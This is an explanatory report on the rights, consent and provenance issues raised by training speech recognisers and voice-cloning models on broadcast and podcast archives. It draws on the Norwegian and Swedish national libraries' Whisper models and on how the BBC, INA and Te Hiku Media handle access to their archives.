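# Consent and provenance for broadcast, archive and podcast audio in speech model training

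## Who has rights in a voice recording, and how speech models use it

Speech models are computer systems that turn speech into text or text into speech. Developers train them on recordings of people talking, sometimes millions of hours' worth. Radio, television and podcasts are an obvious source because the sound is clean, the speakers are varied and some archives go back decades. The people on those recordings agreed to appear in a programme, but most never agreed to let the recordings be used to train a model, and nobody could have asked them before the technology existed. Consent here means a person's agreement to a particular use of a recording or a voice. Provenance is the record of where a recording came from, who made it and what others did with it later.

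Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, as in automatic subtitles. Speech synthesis, also called text-to-speech, produces spoken audio from text. Voice cloning is synthesis that imitates a particular person's voice, and zero-shot cloning does this from a short sample, without further training on that speaker. Training a recogniser on an old interview helps it transcribe other people's speech, but a cloning system can use the same interview to produce sentences in the interviewee's voice that they never spoke.

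### From recording to synthetic voice

Many modern speech synthesis systems use the method of language models, which generate text one small unit, or token, at a time. Audio is not already divided into tokens, and one second of it at a quality common in speech synthesis is a string of 24,000 measurements, so developers first compress it with a neural codec. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) describes the usual design, in which an encoder compresses the signal, a quantizer replaces each piece of the result with an entry from a fixed codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the sound. The index numbers of those entries are the acoustic tokens.

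This compression preserves the speaker's voice. In *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation*, an account of Google DeepMind's speech models, Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi (2024) explain that acoustic tokens hold everything needed to rebuild the audio, including prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and timbre (the characteristic sound of a voice). Turning a recording into tokens makes it easier to model but does not anonymise it.

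The French company Mistral published unusually full details of one such system in *Voxtral TTS* (2026). Its codec divides speech into 12.5 frames a second and describes each frame with 37 tokens, one mainly for the content of the speech and 36 for its sound, so a three-second clip becomes about 1,400 tokens. In pretraining, the long first round of training on very large data, the model receives a clip of a voice and the text of another utterance, and predicts the tokens of the recording of that utterance. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error on those tokens alone. This trains the model to produce new words in the voice from the clip, whoever that voice belongs to.

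Mistral used speech recognisers twice in this process. Its own recogniser produced the transcripts for pretraining, and OpenAI's Whisper supplied the signal that ties the codec's content token to the spoken words. A broadcaster that licenses its archive only for training recognisers may therefore help to build a synthesiser, even if no synthesiser trains on the archive's audio.

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes pretraining on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages, followed by light fine-tuning on particular speakers. Borsos and colleagues pretrained on hundreds of thousands of hours from sources they did not name, then fine-tuned on a far smaller set of unscripted conversations by voice actors. Such proportions are typical of the field, and they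 matter for consent because the people a developer hires, and can easily ask, supply only a small share of the data.

A developer can also fine-tune a model on recordings of one person. *M5-TTS* (2026) reports results for this method separately from zero-shot cloning because the two work differently. Fine-tuning makes the voice part of the model's parameters, where a label in the input selects it, while zero-shot cloning takes the voice from a recording supplied with the request.

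The request contains the text to speak and a reference clip, a short recording of the voice to imitate. Voxtral takes clips of 3 to 30 seconds. The codec turns the clip into tokens, the model predicts the tokens of the new speech, and the decoder turns those into sound. This process doesn't change the model's parameters. Qwen3-TTS can also work from a speaker embedding alone, which is a list of numbers that software computes from the clip to represent how the speaker sounds. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which tests Qwen3-TTS on several kinds of speech, also describes this method. Someone who deletes the clip but keeps the embedding can still produce the voice.

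### Why a model can imitate someone outside its training data

Some early multi-speaker systems stored one embedding for each training speaker and could produce no other voices. Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google were among the researchers who removed that limit, in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018). They trained a separate network on recordings of 18,000 people, only to tell speakers apart. It turns a clip into an embedding of 256 numbers, which are similar for clips of the same person and dissimilar for clips of different people. A synthesiser trained to generate speech from these embeddings can also use one that matches nobody in its training data, and so produce a new voice.

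The cloning worked only after training on thousands of speakers, and it still reproduced voices from outside the training data less closely. On one of the two test collections, listeners rated the likeness of cloned voices at 4.22 out of 5 for speakers in the training data and 3.28 for speakers outside it.

Later models clone people outside their training data almost as well as people in it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, trained VoiceBox, a synthesis model designed at Meta, on 50,000 hours of English speech from about 7,000 people. They then retrained it from scratch without ten of those people and had both versions clone the ten from three-second clips. On their similarity score, two real recordings of one person average 0.66 and recordings of two different people average 0.09. Leaving the ten out lowered the score of their clones from 0.708 to 0.687, which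 is still about as close as two real recordings of one person. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, found no advantage for people in the training data of F5-TTS, a similar model. It scored 0.657 on ten people from its training data and 0.668 on ten others, though the two groups came from different collections of speech.

The experiment withdrew only ten of 7,000 people, so it doesn't show what would happen if most speakers refused. Jia and colleagues needed thousands of voices before their model could clone people it hadn't been trained on, so a refusal on that scale would presumably make the model worse. But a single presenter gains almost no protection by staying out of the training data.

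### The rights in one recording

Several people and organisations can hold rights in the same minute of audio. Copyright in the script belongs to the writer or, when staff wrote it as part of their job, usually to the employer. The sound recording has a separate copyright, which belongs to the producer. In Britain and the EU the broadcaster also has a right in the transmission, so recording a programme off air may infringe that right too. These rights protect a particular text, recording or signal, not the sound of a voice, so they don't cover an imitation that copies no recording.

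Actors, musicians and other performers have performer's rights, which are separate from copyright. UK law treats a reading of a literary text as a performance, but ordinarily not a person's answers to an interviewer's questions. The law firm Ashfords says in *AI, copyright and digital replicas* that performers are protected against unauthorised recordings of their performances, but that the UK has no right in the likeness of a voice.

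Data protection law concerns the person recorded rather than the work. In the EU and the UK, a recording of an identifiable living speaker is personal data, and an organisation that uses it needs a lawful basis. Consent is one basis. Others, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the speaker's, require no permission but carry duties to inform people and consider objections. Journalism has a special regime under article 85(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Journalism as Data* (Bouché and Steketee, 2026) examines whether that regime still helps a publisher that licenses its archive for AI, and who is responsible for the processing. It advises publishers to check their own position carefully before signing a licence.

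The right of publicity, which exists in many US states, is the closest right to ownership of a voice. *Protect yourself at all times*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, defines it as a right that protects the commercial value of a person's name, likeness and voice, without requiring proof that the public was confused about a product's origin. The speaker keeps this right when an archive is sold. In *When the Library Talks Back*, the American media lawyer Matthew Harrison writes that the buyer of a talk-radio archive usually gets the copyright in recordings and scripts, which allows repeats and excerpts, but does not automatically get permission to make new performances in the host's voice. Harrison cites *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), in which a US court held that a car advertisement imitating Bette Midler's singing made unauthorised use of her identity.

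Britain has no equivalent. The law firm CMS describes a patchwork of copyright, data protection, trade marks and passing off (a claim against traders who mislead customers about who makes or endorses a product). Ashfords adds that such remedies often protect only celebrities and others with established commercial goodwill. In a March 2026 report, the government accepted that copyright and performer's rights do not deal adequately with digital replicas, synthetic voices or likenesses that represent an identifiable person. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it will consider a new "personality right". No such right existed by late November, when Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026) covered a law firm's campaign for one.

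Contracts affect all of these layers, because most of the rights can be transferred or licensed. A contract can also allow or forbid uses that the general law doesn't address. Harrison advises checking whether the speaker granted rights in name, likeness and voice for future works, whether the permission is limited to the original recordings, and whether it mentions future technology. Older agreements often address none of these points.

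### One programme from 1994

Suppose a British radio station made a programme in 1994 about the closure of a shipyard. A staff presenter wrote and read the script. A welder gave an interview and signed a form that let the station broadcast and repeat it. An actor read a page from a novel still in copyright, and a folk song from a commercial record closed the programme. The table shows whose permission four later uses would need under UK law, assuming no copyright exception applies.

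| Use | Station | Presenter | Welder | Actor | Owners of the novel and the music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebroadcast | Already holds its own rights | No, if the employment contract covers repeats | No, the form covers repeats | Yes, as the contract provides, often for a fee | Yes, for music often through collective licences |
| Train a recogniser | Yes | Perhaps, for the scripted parts; data protection applies | Perhaps, for copyright in the spoken words; data protection applies | Yes | Yes, unless the developer cuts their material |
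| Train a synthesiser | Yes | As for a recogniser | As for a recogniser | Yes | Yes, unless the developer cuts their material |
| Clone the presenter | Probably, to copy the clip | No general right to refuse; data protection, contract and perhaps passing off | No | No | No |

The two training rows are nearly the same, although the resulting systems do very different things. Copyright and performer's rights apply to copying, and a developer copies the same audio whether training a recogniser or a synthesiser. If the station signs a licence for "AI training" without naming a purpose, it has permitted both as far as its own rights go. Purpose matters more under data protection law, because a new purpose must be compatible with the old one or have its own lawful basis. But UK data protection law covers only living people, and a programme more than thirty years old will include people who have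 died.

A developer would probably save trouble by cutting the novel and the song, because their owners have the clearest claims. That would leave the presenter and the welder, who have the weakest claims.

Cloning shortens the list further because it can use a few seconds of the presenter speaking alone, with no novel, song, actor or welder in the clip. The presenter has the most to lose, but in Britain has to rely on laws written for other purposes. In a US state with a right of publicity, commercial use would normally require the presenter's permission (a "yes" in the presenter's column), and the station could not give it on the presenter's behalf unless the contract had transferred the right.

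### Three moments of consent

Someone can ask for consent when a recording is made, when a developer trains a model on it, and when a user clones a voice. Each request concerns a different act and usually goes to a different person.

Consent at recording is agreement to speak into the microphone, normally with a form or contract that lists the permitted uses. This is often the only time anyone deals with every speaker directly, but it is also when everyone knows least about later uses. The UK GDPR, as the British MP Chi Onwurah quotes it in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The welder's form was specific and informed about radio, but it could hardly have been either about zero-shot cloning. Modern research collections have a similar gap. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several speakers, used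 voices cloned from existing speech collections. It acknowledges that a dataset or copyright licence is not in itself consent to cloning, and therefore restricts its synthetic audio to approved, non-commercial research.

Consent at training means agreeing to let an existing recording be used to build or adjust a model. Any request for consent tends to go to whoever controls the recording, such as a broadcaster, a podcast company or a person with a YouTube account. *Emilia2* (2026), which documents a large speech dataset, separates permission to process the audio, to train on it and to publish material derived from it, and does not accept public availability alone as consent. This is stricter than common practice. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate speech synthesis, notes that speaker consent and provenance are often unclear in large datasets collected from the internet,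 and that some technical reports disclose nothing about their data beyond calling it "in-house data".

Consent at cloning is the agreement of the person whose voice a system will imitate. A company that runs a cloning service can require this consent. Voxtral TTS and Qwen3-TTS are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their parameters and run them without going through a company that could require it.

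A single product can treat consent very differently in training and in cloning. *Alania-2* (2026), the documentation of a Turkish synthesis system, lists YouTube videos under Creative Commons licences as the source of its real training speech. The uploader chooses the licence and may not be the speaker. For an instant clone, the customer must state that the speaker has consented, but nothing verifies the statement. A "professional" clone also requires a live reading, which software compares with the voice in the recordings. In Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), seven Illinois journalists and narrators sue Google under laws including a state statute that requires a written release before a company collects voiceprints. They allege that Google obtained recorded consent from hired voice actors and from users of its cloning products, but asked none of the speakers in its pretraining data for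 consent.

Keeping a voice out of the training data does not stop a model from cloning it, as the experiment with the ten missing speakers showed. Preventing that takes a separate measure in the model or the service. Kim and colleagues retrained VoiceBox to respond to clips of the ten speakers with random voices, which lowered the similarity score to 0.169, close to the score for two unrelated people. Lee and colleagues suppress the voice during generation, without retraining. This had a weaker effect, lowering the score from 0.668 to 0.488 for people outside the training data. Both methods require the person who objects to supply recordings of their voice, and the second also needs a stored pool of objectors' speaker embeddings.

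## Norway and Sweden: national libraries that train on broadcast archives

The national libraries of Norway and Sweden hold copies of much of their countries' broadcasting, and both have used them to train speech recognisers. The National Library of Norway made NB-Whisper, and the National Library of Sweden (Kungliga biblioteket, or KB) made KB-Whisper. Each library fine-tuned Whisper, the recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, on its own country's speech.

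### How the libraries came to have the recordings

Swedish law requires publishers and broadcasters to give the national library a copy of what they put out, a duty known as legal deposit. Love Börjeson, who heads the library's data lab, KBLab, says in the AIAW Podcast's *E150* that the law dates from 1661 and began as a tool of censorship. Vesterbacka (2024) says in *KB-labb*, a set of slides about the lab's work, that the law now covers radio, television and podcasts, and that the library receives everything broadcast. The people on the recordings have no part in the process.

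A library can hold a recording without having the right to train on it. Vesterbacka's slides end with the text of two Swedish copyright rules that implement EU exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. One rule, which closely fits a national library, lets research organisations, public libraries and archives copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for research. Rights holders cannot opt out, and contract terms that restrict the rule are void. The library must store the copies securely, keep them no longer than necessary and use them for no other purpose.

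The National Library of Sweden has found the law on deposited material unclear. In comments on a proposed copyright reform, it asked lawmakers to specify whether a provision on legal deposit covered only the delivery of copies or also other uses.

SVT, Sweden's public television broadcaster, does not deposit its subtitles with the library, according to Vesterbacka. The library got them by cooperating with SVT, which wanted better speech recognisers to automate its own subtitling. The cooperation gave the library access to annotated material with details such as speakers' dialects, accents and ages. SVT could have refused to cooperate, but it could not have kept its broadcasts out of the library.

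The Norwegian case is less well documented. *Whispering in Norwegian* (Kummervold, de la Rosa et al., 2024) describes training NB-Whisper on programmes and subtitles from the public broadcaster NRK, but mentions neither a legal basis nor an agreement with NRK. The National Library of Norway's model card, *NB-Whisper Large Distilled Turbo BETA*, attributes the subtitles to the library's digital collection. The library most likely obtained the material through legal deposit, but that may not have settled whether it could use the material for training. In an undated submission to the government, *Nasjonalbibliotekets innspill til digitalmarkedsdirektivet*, the library argued that the research provisions of the deposit act should also cover data mining, which suggests that the act did not clearly do so already.

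In December 2025 the Norwegian government, acting through the National Library of Norway, agreed terms with the press publishers' association for training text models on newspaper articles, according to the library's licensing page. The publishers receive compensation, according to the library's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026). The text of the agreement, Kopinor's *Trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), gives the library no right to pass the training collection to third parties. Kummervold and colleagues describe no such payment or conditions for the NRK material.

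### Turning subtitles into training labels

A speech recogniser learns from audio paired with text, called a label. Paying people to transcribe thousands of hours word for word is expensive. Subtitles already exist, but their writers shorten and rephrase what people say to fit the screen. Kummervold and colleagues estimate that the subtitles for the NRK material would differ from a word-for-word transcript by a word error rate of about 30%. Word error rate is the number of words that someone would have to replace, remove or add to match the reference text, divided by the number of words in that text.

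The Norwegian team first used the timestamps in the subtitle files to match each subtitle to a stretch of audio. It removed text that nobody had spoken, such as speakers' names, staff credits and the marks that separate simultaneous speakers. It then joined short subtitles into longer segments, because Whisper processes up to 30 seconds of audio at a time. It also took some stretches without speech from the same programmes.

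Training began on all of this material, including the paraphrases. The team then had the resulting models transcribe the whole collection, and compared their output with the labels. It deleted a segment if:

- the first or last words did not roughly match, which suggests bad timing;
- the label contained a run of more than three words that no model had heard, such as a transcriber's comment;
- the models had heard a run of more than three words that was missing from the label;
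- the names in the label did not fit, a common problem in the parliamentary record, where editors add or spell out names.

The team left the labels unchanged and trained the models for another 50,000 steps on the remaining segments, mainly to reduce hallucinations, which are transcripts of things nobody said.

*Welcome KB-Whisper, a new fine-tuned Swedish Whisper model!* (Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues, 2025) describes how KBLab filtered its data before training. The lab cut recordings into 30-second pieces, had two existing speech recognisers transcribe each one, and scored how closely the subtitle matched the two transcripts. It used a low threshold to select a large set for the first round of training, which was more likely to include rare names and words. It then used stricter thresholds to select two smaller sets for a second round, which produced one version that writes condensed,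 subtitle-like text and another that keeps closer to the spoken words.

| Hours of material | NB-Whisper, first round | NB-Whisper, second round | KB-Whisper, first round | KB-Whisper, second round (subtitle style) | KB-Whisper, second round (closer to speech) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitled programmes | 16,518 | 2,478 | 34,261 | 6,928 | 3,110 |
| Programme sound without speech | 715 | 312 | – | – | – |
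| Parliament | 2,230 | 523 | 21,949 | 8,710 | 5,119 |
| Audiobooks | 2,461 | 2,275 | – | – | – |
| Sentences read aloud (NST) | 260 | 490 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Dialect archive | – | – | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Total | 22,184 | 6,078 | 56,514 | 15,942 | 8,533 |

The second round kept only 15% of the NRK subtitle hours, compared with 92% of the audiobooks. The discarded programmes still influenced the model, because the first 200,000 training steps used them.

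Even the total for NB-Whisper is uncertain. *Status for norsk talegjenkjenning* (Solberg, Røsok and colleagues, 2024), by staff at the same library, puts it at around 50,000 hours. A company that hosts the model gives 66,000 (Olsson, *Better speech-to-text for Norwegian and multilingual audio*). The table leaves out altered copies of the data, such as versions with English translations as labels, and these copies may explain part of the difference.

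### How much the recognisers improved

Both libraries compared their largest model with Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's best version at the time. The figures are word error rates, so lower is better. Bokmål and Nynorsk are the two official written forms of Norwegian.

| Test set | Whisper large-v3 | Library's model |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian, FLEURS (Bokmål) | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| Norwegian, NST (Bokmål) | 6.8% | 2.2% |
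| Norwegian, Common Voice (Nynorsk) | 30.0% | 12.6% |
| Swedish, FLEURS | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Swedish, Common Voice | 9.5% | 4.1% |
| Swedish, NST | 11.3% | 5.2% |

The NST results slightly overstate how well the libraries' models perform, because both libraries also trained on other recordings from that collection. All three test sets consist of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation.

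Solberg and colleagues ran a harder test on ten hours of NRK radio and television with 360 speakers. In Bokmål, the word error rate was 30.2% for OpenAI's large model, 18.7% for NB-Whisper, and 11.9% for a version of NB-Whisper tuned for word-for-word transcription. NB-Whisper had an advantage because it had trained on NRK programmes, possibly including some of the test recordings, though the testers thought any effect of that overlap was probably small. Word error rate also counts harmless paraphrases as errors. In one example, a speaker restarted a sentence twice and OpenAI's model wrote down only the final attempt, dropping seven of thirteen words, for an error rate of 54%. But NB-Whisper was also ahead on a measure that compares meaning instead of exact words.

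The case for using the archives rests mainly on results like these. In its submission, the Norwegian library argued that developers can find enough material for large languages on the internet but need other sources for small ones, especially library collections. Norwegian has no official spoken standard, and Kummervold and colleagues cite a dialect collection with 38 pronunciations of the word for "who". Better training also allows smaller models. A version of KB-Whisper one-sixth the size of Whisper large-v3 beat it on all three Swedish tests, and its smaller size makes it cheaper for a hospital or public office to transcribe sensitive recordings on its own computers. Suppliers already sell speech-to-text tools based on NB-Whisper, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health's *NB-Whisper*, which also warns health services about hallucinations.

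Neither team reports training a version without broadcasts, so the results don't show how much of the improvement required them. Sweden had almost 22,000 hours of parliamentary speech, recorded for the public record, and a model trained on that alone might have achieved much of the gain. Norway had less speech from other sources. Its open parliamentary collection has about 5,200 hours, of which 2,230 went into the first round, and the NST recordings, made specifically for speech recognition, come to only 540 hours. Politicians in parliament are also a less varied group of speakers than the people on local radio, so without broadcasts, recognition of dialects would probably have suffered most.

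### The web audio underneath

The libraries' figures cover only the speech they added. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of subtitled video and audio from the internet, and according to Solberg and colleagues, nobody outside the company knows where the videos came from. Vesterbacka calls the origin of the Swedish part "unclear". The training data could include clips from NRK or SVT that someone had put online, and neither library can check.

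The web audio still influences the fine-tuned models, though how much is hard to say. NB-Whisper trained for 250,000 steps of 1,024 segments each and Whisper for about a million steps of 256, so both processed roughly the same number of segments, many of them repeatedly. Solberg and colleagues therefore regard NB-Whisper as a model in its own right with Whisper's design. That fairly describes the effort involved, but the web audio still cannot be traced. It also influenced KB-Whisper in a second way, because Whisper large-v3 was one of the two recognisers used to decide which Swedish subtitles were good enough to keep.

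KBLab also added web audio, with subtitles, from YouTube channels with Swedish content. Vesterbacka and colleagues do not name the channels or give their hours separately from television. Both libraries document their training data by collection, not by programme. A regular NRK presenter can safely assume that their voice is in NB-Whisper, but someone interviewed once on the regional news has no way to find out whether theirs is.

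Norway's next speech recogniser has the same structure but less documentation. In June, the National Library of Norway (2026) released test versions built on Qwen3-ASR, an open recogniser from Alibaba's Qwen Team. The library's AI lab, NbAiLab, lists no training sources on the model card for one of them, *nb-asr-beta-qwen06b-lunde05*.

### What speakers knew and what the libraries released

Neither Kummervold and colleagues nor Vesterbacka and colleagues mention notifying the people on the recordings or giving them a way to object, or say which lawful basis they relied on under data protection law. A copyright objection from a Swedish interviewee would have achieved nothing, because the deposit is compulsory and the research exception has no opt-out. An objection under data protection law might achieve more, but the interviewee would first have to know that the library had used the programme.

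The libraries released their models but not the broadcast archives used to train them. The speech collections they describe as open are about 23,000 hours from the Swedish parliament, the Norwegian parliamentary collection, the NST recordings, and 24 hours of Norwegian podcasts and live events. In its submission, the Norwegian library had suggested that outsiders could train models on a library's own platform, so that the material never changed hands. In practice, the libraries relied on other organisations' computers. KBLab trained on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, while the Norwegian team used Google's processors and had Google Translate produce English versions of most of its Bokmål text. An archive can therefore stay closed to the public while its material is processed outside the library.

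The National Library of Norway's *nb-whisper-large* is under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the University of Gothenburg's Språkbanken lists the same licence for KB-Whisper. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell a model for any purpose, provided they keep the notices. Börjeson says the library shares KB-Whisper "as a research result". The Swedish exception limits what the library may do with its copies of the programmes but does not mention models trained on them, so it is unclear whether a research exception can cover a model that companies then sell access to.

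### Whether a recogniser exposes a voice

NB-Whisper produces only a transcript from a clip that a cloning model could use to imitate a presenter. It first converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. An encoder turns the spectrogram into internal numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into text. Neither part can generate sound, so NB-Whisper can't imitate a person whose voice helped to train it, whatever its licence allows.

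A recogniser is still not anonymous. Its encoder could retain information about who is speaking, since accent and pitch affect how words sound, and a model can sometimes repeat text from its training data. Neither library reports testing how much anyone could recover about a speaker this way. But being in the training data looks much less risky for an individual than having a cloning model fine-tuned on their voice.

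The stronger objection is to what other people can do with a good recogniser. Mistral used its own recogniser to transcribe audio for training a synthesiser, and a developer could do the same with KB-Whisper and thousands of hours of Swedish podcasts. SVT's subtitles would then have helped to build a system that imitates voices, even though SVT cooperated to get better subtitles. Developers also reuse parts of recognisers in other projects. *Hearing voices at the National Library* (Malmsten, Haffenden and Börjeson, 2022) describes VoxRex, an earlier KBLab model that learned from untranscribed speech. According to Solberg and colleagues, VoxRex was trained on 10,000 hours of Swedish local radio, and the Norwegian library then fine-tuned it to transcribe Norwegian. KBLab later used it as the second check on KB-Whisper's subtitles. These uses were all in speech recognition, but people who spoke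 on a local station in Sweden could hardly have foreseen any of them.

Open recordings create a more direct risk of voice imitation. The parliamentary collections pair speech with text, which is also what a developer needs to train a synthesiser. Solberg and colleagues praise the Norwegian parliamentary data for its detailed information about speakers. This information helps researchers balance dialects, and it would equally help someone find clean clips of a particular politician. Members of parliament speak on the record, so they have less reason to expect privacy than a radio guest, but they have at least as much reason to fear imitation.

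A licence could rule out some of these uses. The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026), written for the text models trained on newspapers, forbids using a model to intentionally recreate training material, including personal data, and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to keep that restriction. If the library applied it to a recogniser, it would forbid attempts to extract what people said in the training recordings, but it would not stop a developer from transcribing somebody else's podcast with the recogniser and training a synthesiser on the result, because that recreates nothing from the library's archive.

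## The BBC, INA and Te Hiku Media: broadcasters decide who may train on their archives

The national libraries of Norway and Sweden trained their own models on programmes that other organisations had made. Holders of broadcast archives also have to decide how to respond to outside developers who want the recordings. The BBC objects to unlicensed use but wants to sell licences. France's Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA) has joined a national AI project. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, builds its own models and has refused to give its recordings to outside companies.

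### The BBC: no to scraping, yes to licensing

The BBC made its clearest statement on outside training in March 2024, after the Financial Times reported that the broadcaster was in talks to sell technology companies access to its archive. According to Arab News, the BBC replied that it had no agreement letting anyone use its archive to train large language models (the text generators behind products such as ChatGPT) for commercial tools. In that reply, the BBC did not deny the talks or mention speech models.

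In *Neck-Deep in Digital Oil?* (2026), Brecht Declercq describes the BBC as negotiating with several companies, but relies on press coverage from that same week in 2024. Declercq is head of archives at RSI, Switzerland's Italian-language public broadcaster, and a former president of FIAT/IFTA, the international federation of television archives.

In 2024 the BBC was also considering a text model of its own for internal use, but it has since dropped the idea. In July 2026 its chair, Samir Shah, told a House of Lords committee that the BBC could not match large technology companies' spending, and that he did not think it could still develop its own large language model. Matt Brittin, the new director-general and a former Google executive, was more open to helping build a "sovereign" model, under national control, with partners. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected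 oral evidence* (2026), one member, Lord Tarassenko, argued that the builders of such a model would fully control the training data and would follow UK law. Brittin agreed, but pointed out that the public wants the BBC to be independent of government, which would complicate a state-backed project. The exchange did not cover which recordings the BBC might contribute.

Brittin also told the committee that licence fee payers believe the BBC owns its whole archive, which it does not. The Communications Act 2003 opened BBC commissioning, except for news, to independent producers and, as Shah explained, gave those producers the rights. Brittin said this is why BritBox, a streaming service in the United States, offers a smaller selection than people expect. A training licence would be limited for the same reason, because although the BBC could probably include its news and many programmes made by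 its own staff, it would often need an independent company's agreement to include a drama or documentary that company made. Both men want to revisit the terms of trade with producers, which could change what the BBC can license.

The BBC has been firmer about companies that take material without asking. In June 2025 it threatened to seek an injunction against Perplexity, an AI search company, unless Perplexity stopped scraping BBC content, deleted the copies it had used for training and proposed compensation. Perplexity called the claims "manipulative and opportunistic", according to The Financial Express's *BBC threatens legal action against AI start-up Perplexity over content scraping*. Lennox's *BBC, FT Want To Strike Licensing Deals With AI Developers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the BBC joined the Financial Times and other British news organisations in a coalition that wants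 licensing frameworks for AI developers. The BBC therefore seems to object only to unpaid and unauthorised training.

The BBC's control over its archive does not extend to everything it has already published. Brittin told the Lords that BBC News has 20 million subscribers on YouTube. iMEdD Lab reports that collectors of AI training data have taken news publishers' videos from YouTube, and quotes the New York Times as saying that it had authorised nobody to use its videos in this way. A developer who has a dataset of such videos has little need to ask an archive for recent news.

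### INA: powers granted by statute

INA began work in 1975, after France broke up its state broadcaster. Taurino explains in *Dialogues with Audiovisual Archives* that INA receives state funding but also sells its material, so it is both a heritage institution and a business.

The French broadcasting law of 30 September 1986 makes INA responsible for preserving the archives of the national public broadcasters and gives it the right to exploit extracts from them, starting one year after first broadcast. INA also receives copies of French radio and television programmes through legal deposit, but legal deposit only allows it to preserve them and show them to researchers, not to sell them.

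French law normally requires a performer's written permission for each use of a performance. For INA's archive, the 1986 law replaces that requirement with agreements between INA and performers or their unions, which set the conditions of use and the payment. The heirs of the jazz drummer Kenny Clarke challenged this rule after INA sold recordings of his performances on its website without their permission. Spedidam, a society that manages performers' rights, supported them. France's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether European law allowed the rule.

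In November 2019, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Spedidam v INA* (C-484/18) that a country may presume that a performer who took part in a programme for broadcast authorised both the recording and its later exploitation by the archive. EU law gives performers the exclusive right to authorise copying and online distribution, but does not require the authorisation to be in writing. Consent can be implicit if the performer knew about the intended use, and someone who goes to a studio to take part in a programme for broadcast knows what the recording is for. The presumption must be rebuttable, so a performer or heir can defeat it by proving that there was no consent.

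No court has ruled on whether the presumption also covers AI training. INA could argue that it does, since Clarke died in 1985 and could not have foreseen sales on a website, and the court did not treat that as an obstacle. But the court's reasoning depends on what a performer knew in the studio. The argument for presumed consent is much weaker for AI training, because a website sells the recorded concert itself, while a synthesiser trained on the recording produces something else. The presumption also applies only to performers, so it usually would not cover a passer-by who answered a reporter's question in 1975. The ruling does not deal with data protection.

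According to Declercq, INA is working with the Bibliothèque nationale de France and the French companies Artefact, Giskard and Mistral on Argimi, a project to develop a sovereign large language model, and has for now given up on a commercial agreement with big technology companies. If INA supplied only transcripts, the model would learn from what people said but not from their voices. This matters because Mistral also makes Voxtral TTS, which clones voices.

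### Te Hiku Media: guardianship instead of ownership

Te Hiku Media broadcasts in Māori from Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to the local iwi, or tribes. Its archive includes decades of interviews with elders who grew up speaking the language. Te Hiku wanted to transcribe the interviews so that learners could search them, but transcribing by hand was slow and no commercial recogniser handled Māori well enough.

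Te Hiku could not train a speech recogniser on the archive alone, because most of the recordings had no transcripts. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud on a website, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used these readings to train DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla, and reported that it got about 86% of words right. A later system reached 92%. The readers knew they were helping to build a recogniser, while the elders in the archive had agreed only to be on the radio. Neither library reports that anyone on the NRK or SVT recordings knew their speech would help build one.

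Te Hiku shares its data and software under its own Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. Under this principle, Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they came from rather than owning them. Anyone who wants to use them must ask Te Hiku, which grants access to applicants who agree to respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers consented to and return any benefit to Māori. By contrast, the Apache 2.0 licence on NB-Whisper lets anyone use the model without asking. The Kaitiakitanga licence gives Te Hiku a lot of discretion, since people can disagree about what counts as a benefit to Māori.

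The American company Lionbridge was among those that wanted Māori speech data, and Te Hiku turned it down. New Zealand schools had punished earlier generations of Māori children for speaking their language. Te Hiku's leaders argued that foreign companies should not collect the language and sell it back to those children's descendants as a service. They compared the loss of data to the loss of Māori land.

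Archivists elsewhere make similar exceptions. Padilla (2026) opened a mailing-list discussion among library, archive and museum staff, *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests*. Padilla is sceptical of attempts to control how AI companies use collections, but would keep restrictions on indigenous data and oral histories. In the same discussion, Ingrid Mason of the National Museum of Australia described a card catalogue with very sensitive information about First Nations people, and wrote that its data would almost certainly never reach a technology company. Mason favours "mediated" access, in which an institution negotiates conditions before making material available.

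A licence binds only those who need the licensor's material. Te Hiku had kept its elders' recordings away from outside companies, but it could not stop OpenAI from building a Māori recogniser out of other material. OpenAI's paper on Whisper lists more than 1,300 hours of audio classed as Māori, collected from the web. Te Hiku's researchers objected publicly when they found out.

### What old contracts leave unsold

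Archives sold recordings long before AI. BBC Motion Gallery, the corporation's footage business, has around 200,000 clips online and draws on more than a million hours of material, according to *Archive meets the algorithm* (Fry, 2026). Its customers include YouTube producers and podcasters. They typically want a few minutes for one production, which leaves time to check who appears in the clip and what music is playing. A model developer wants thousands of hours at once, too much to check recording by recording at a reasonable cost.

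Developers are interested in broadcast archives because they contain so much speech. Declercq estimates that a million hours of digitised radio, which several European archives hold, contain as many words as 10 million newspaper pages, about four times what the New York Times has published since 1851. Professional production also makes the material more reliable, and catalogue entries written by people help developers check a model's output.

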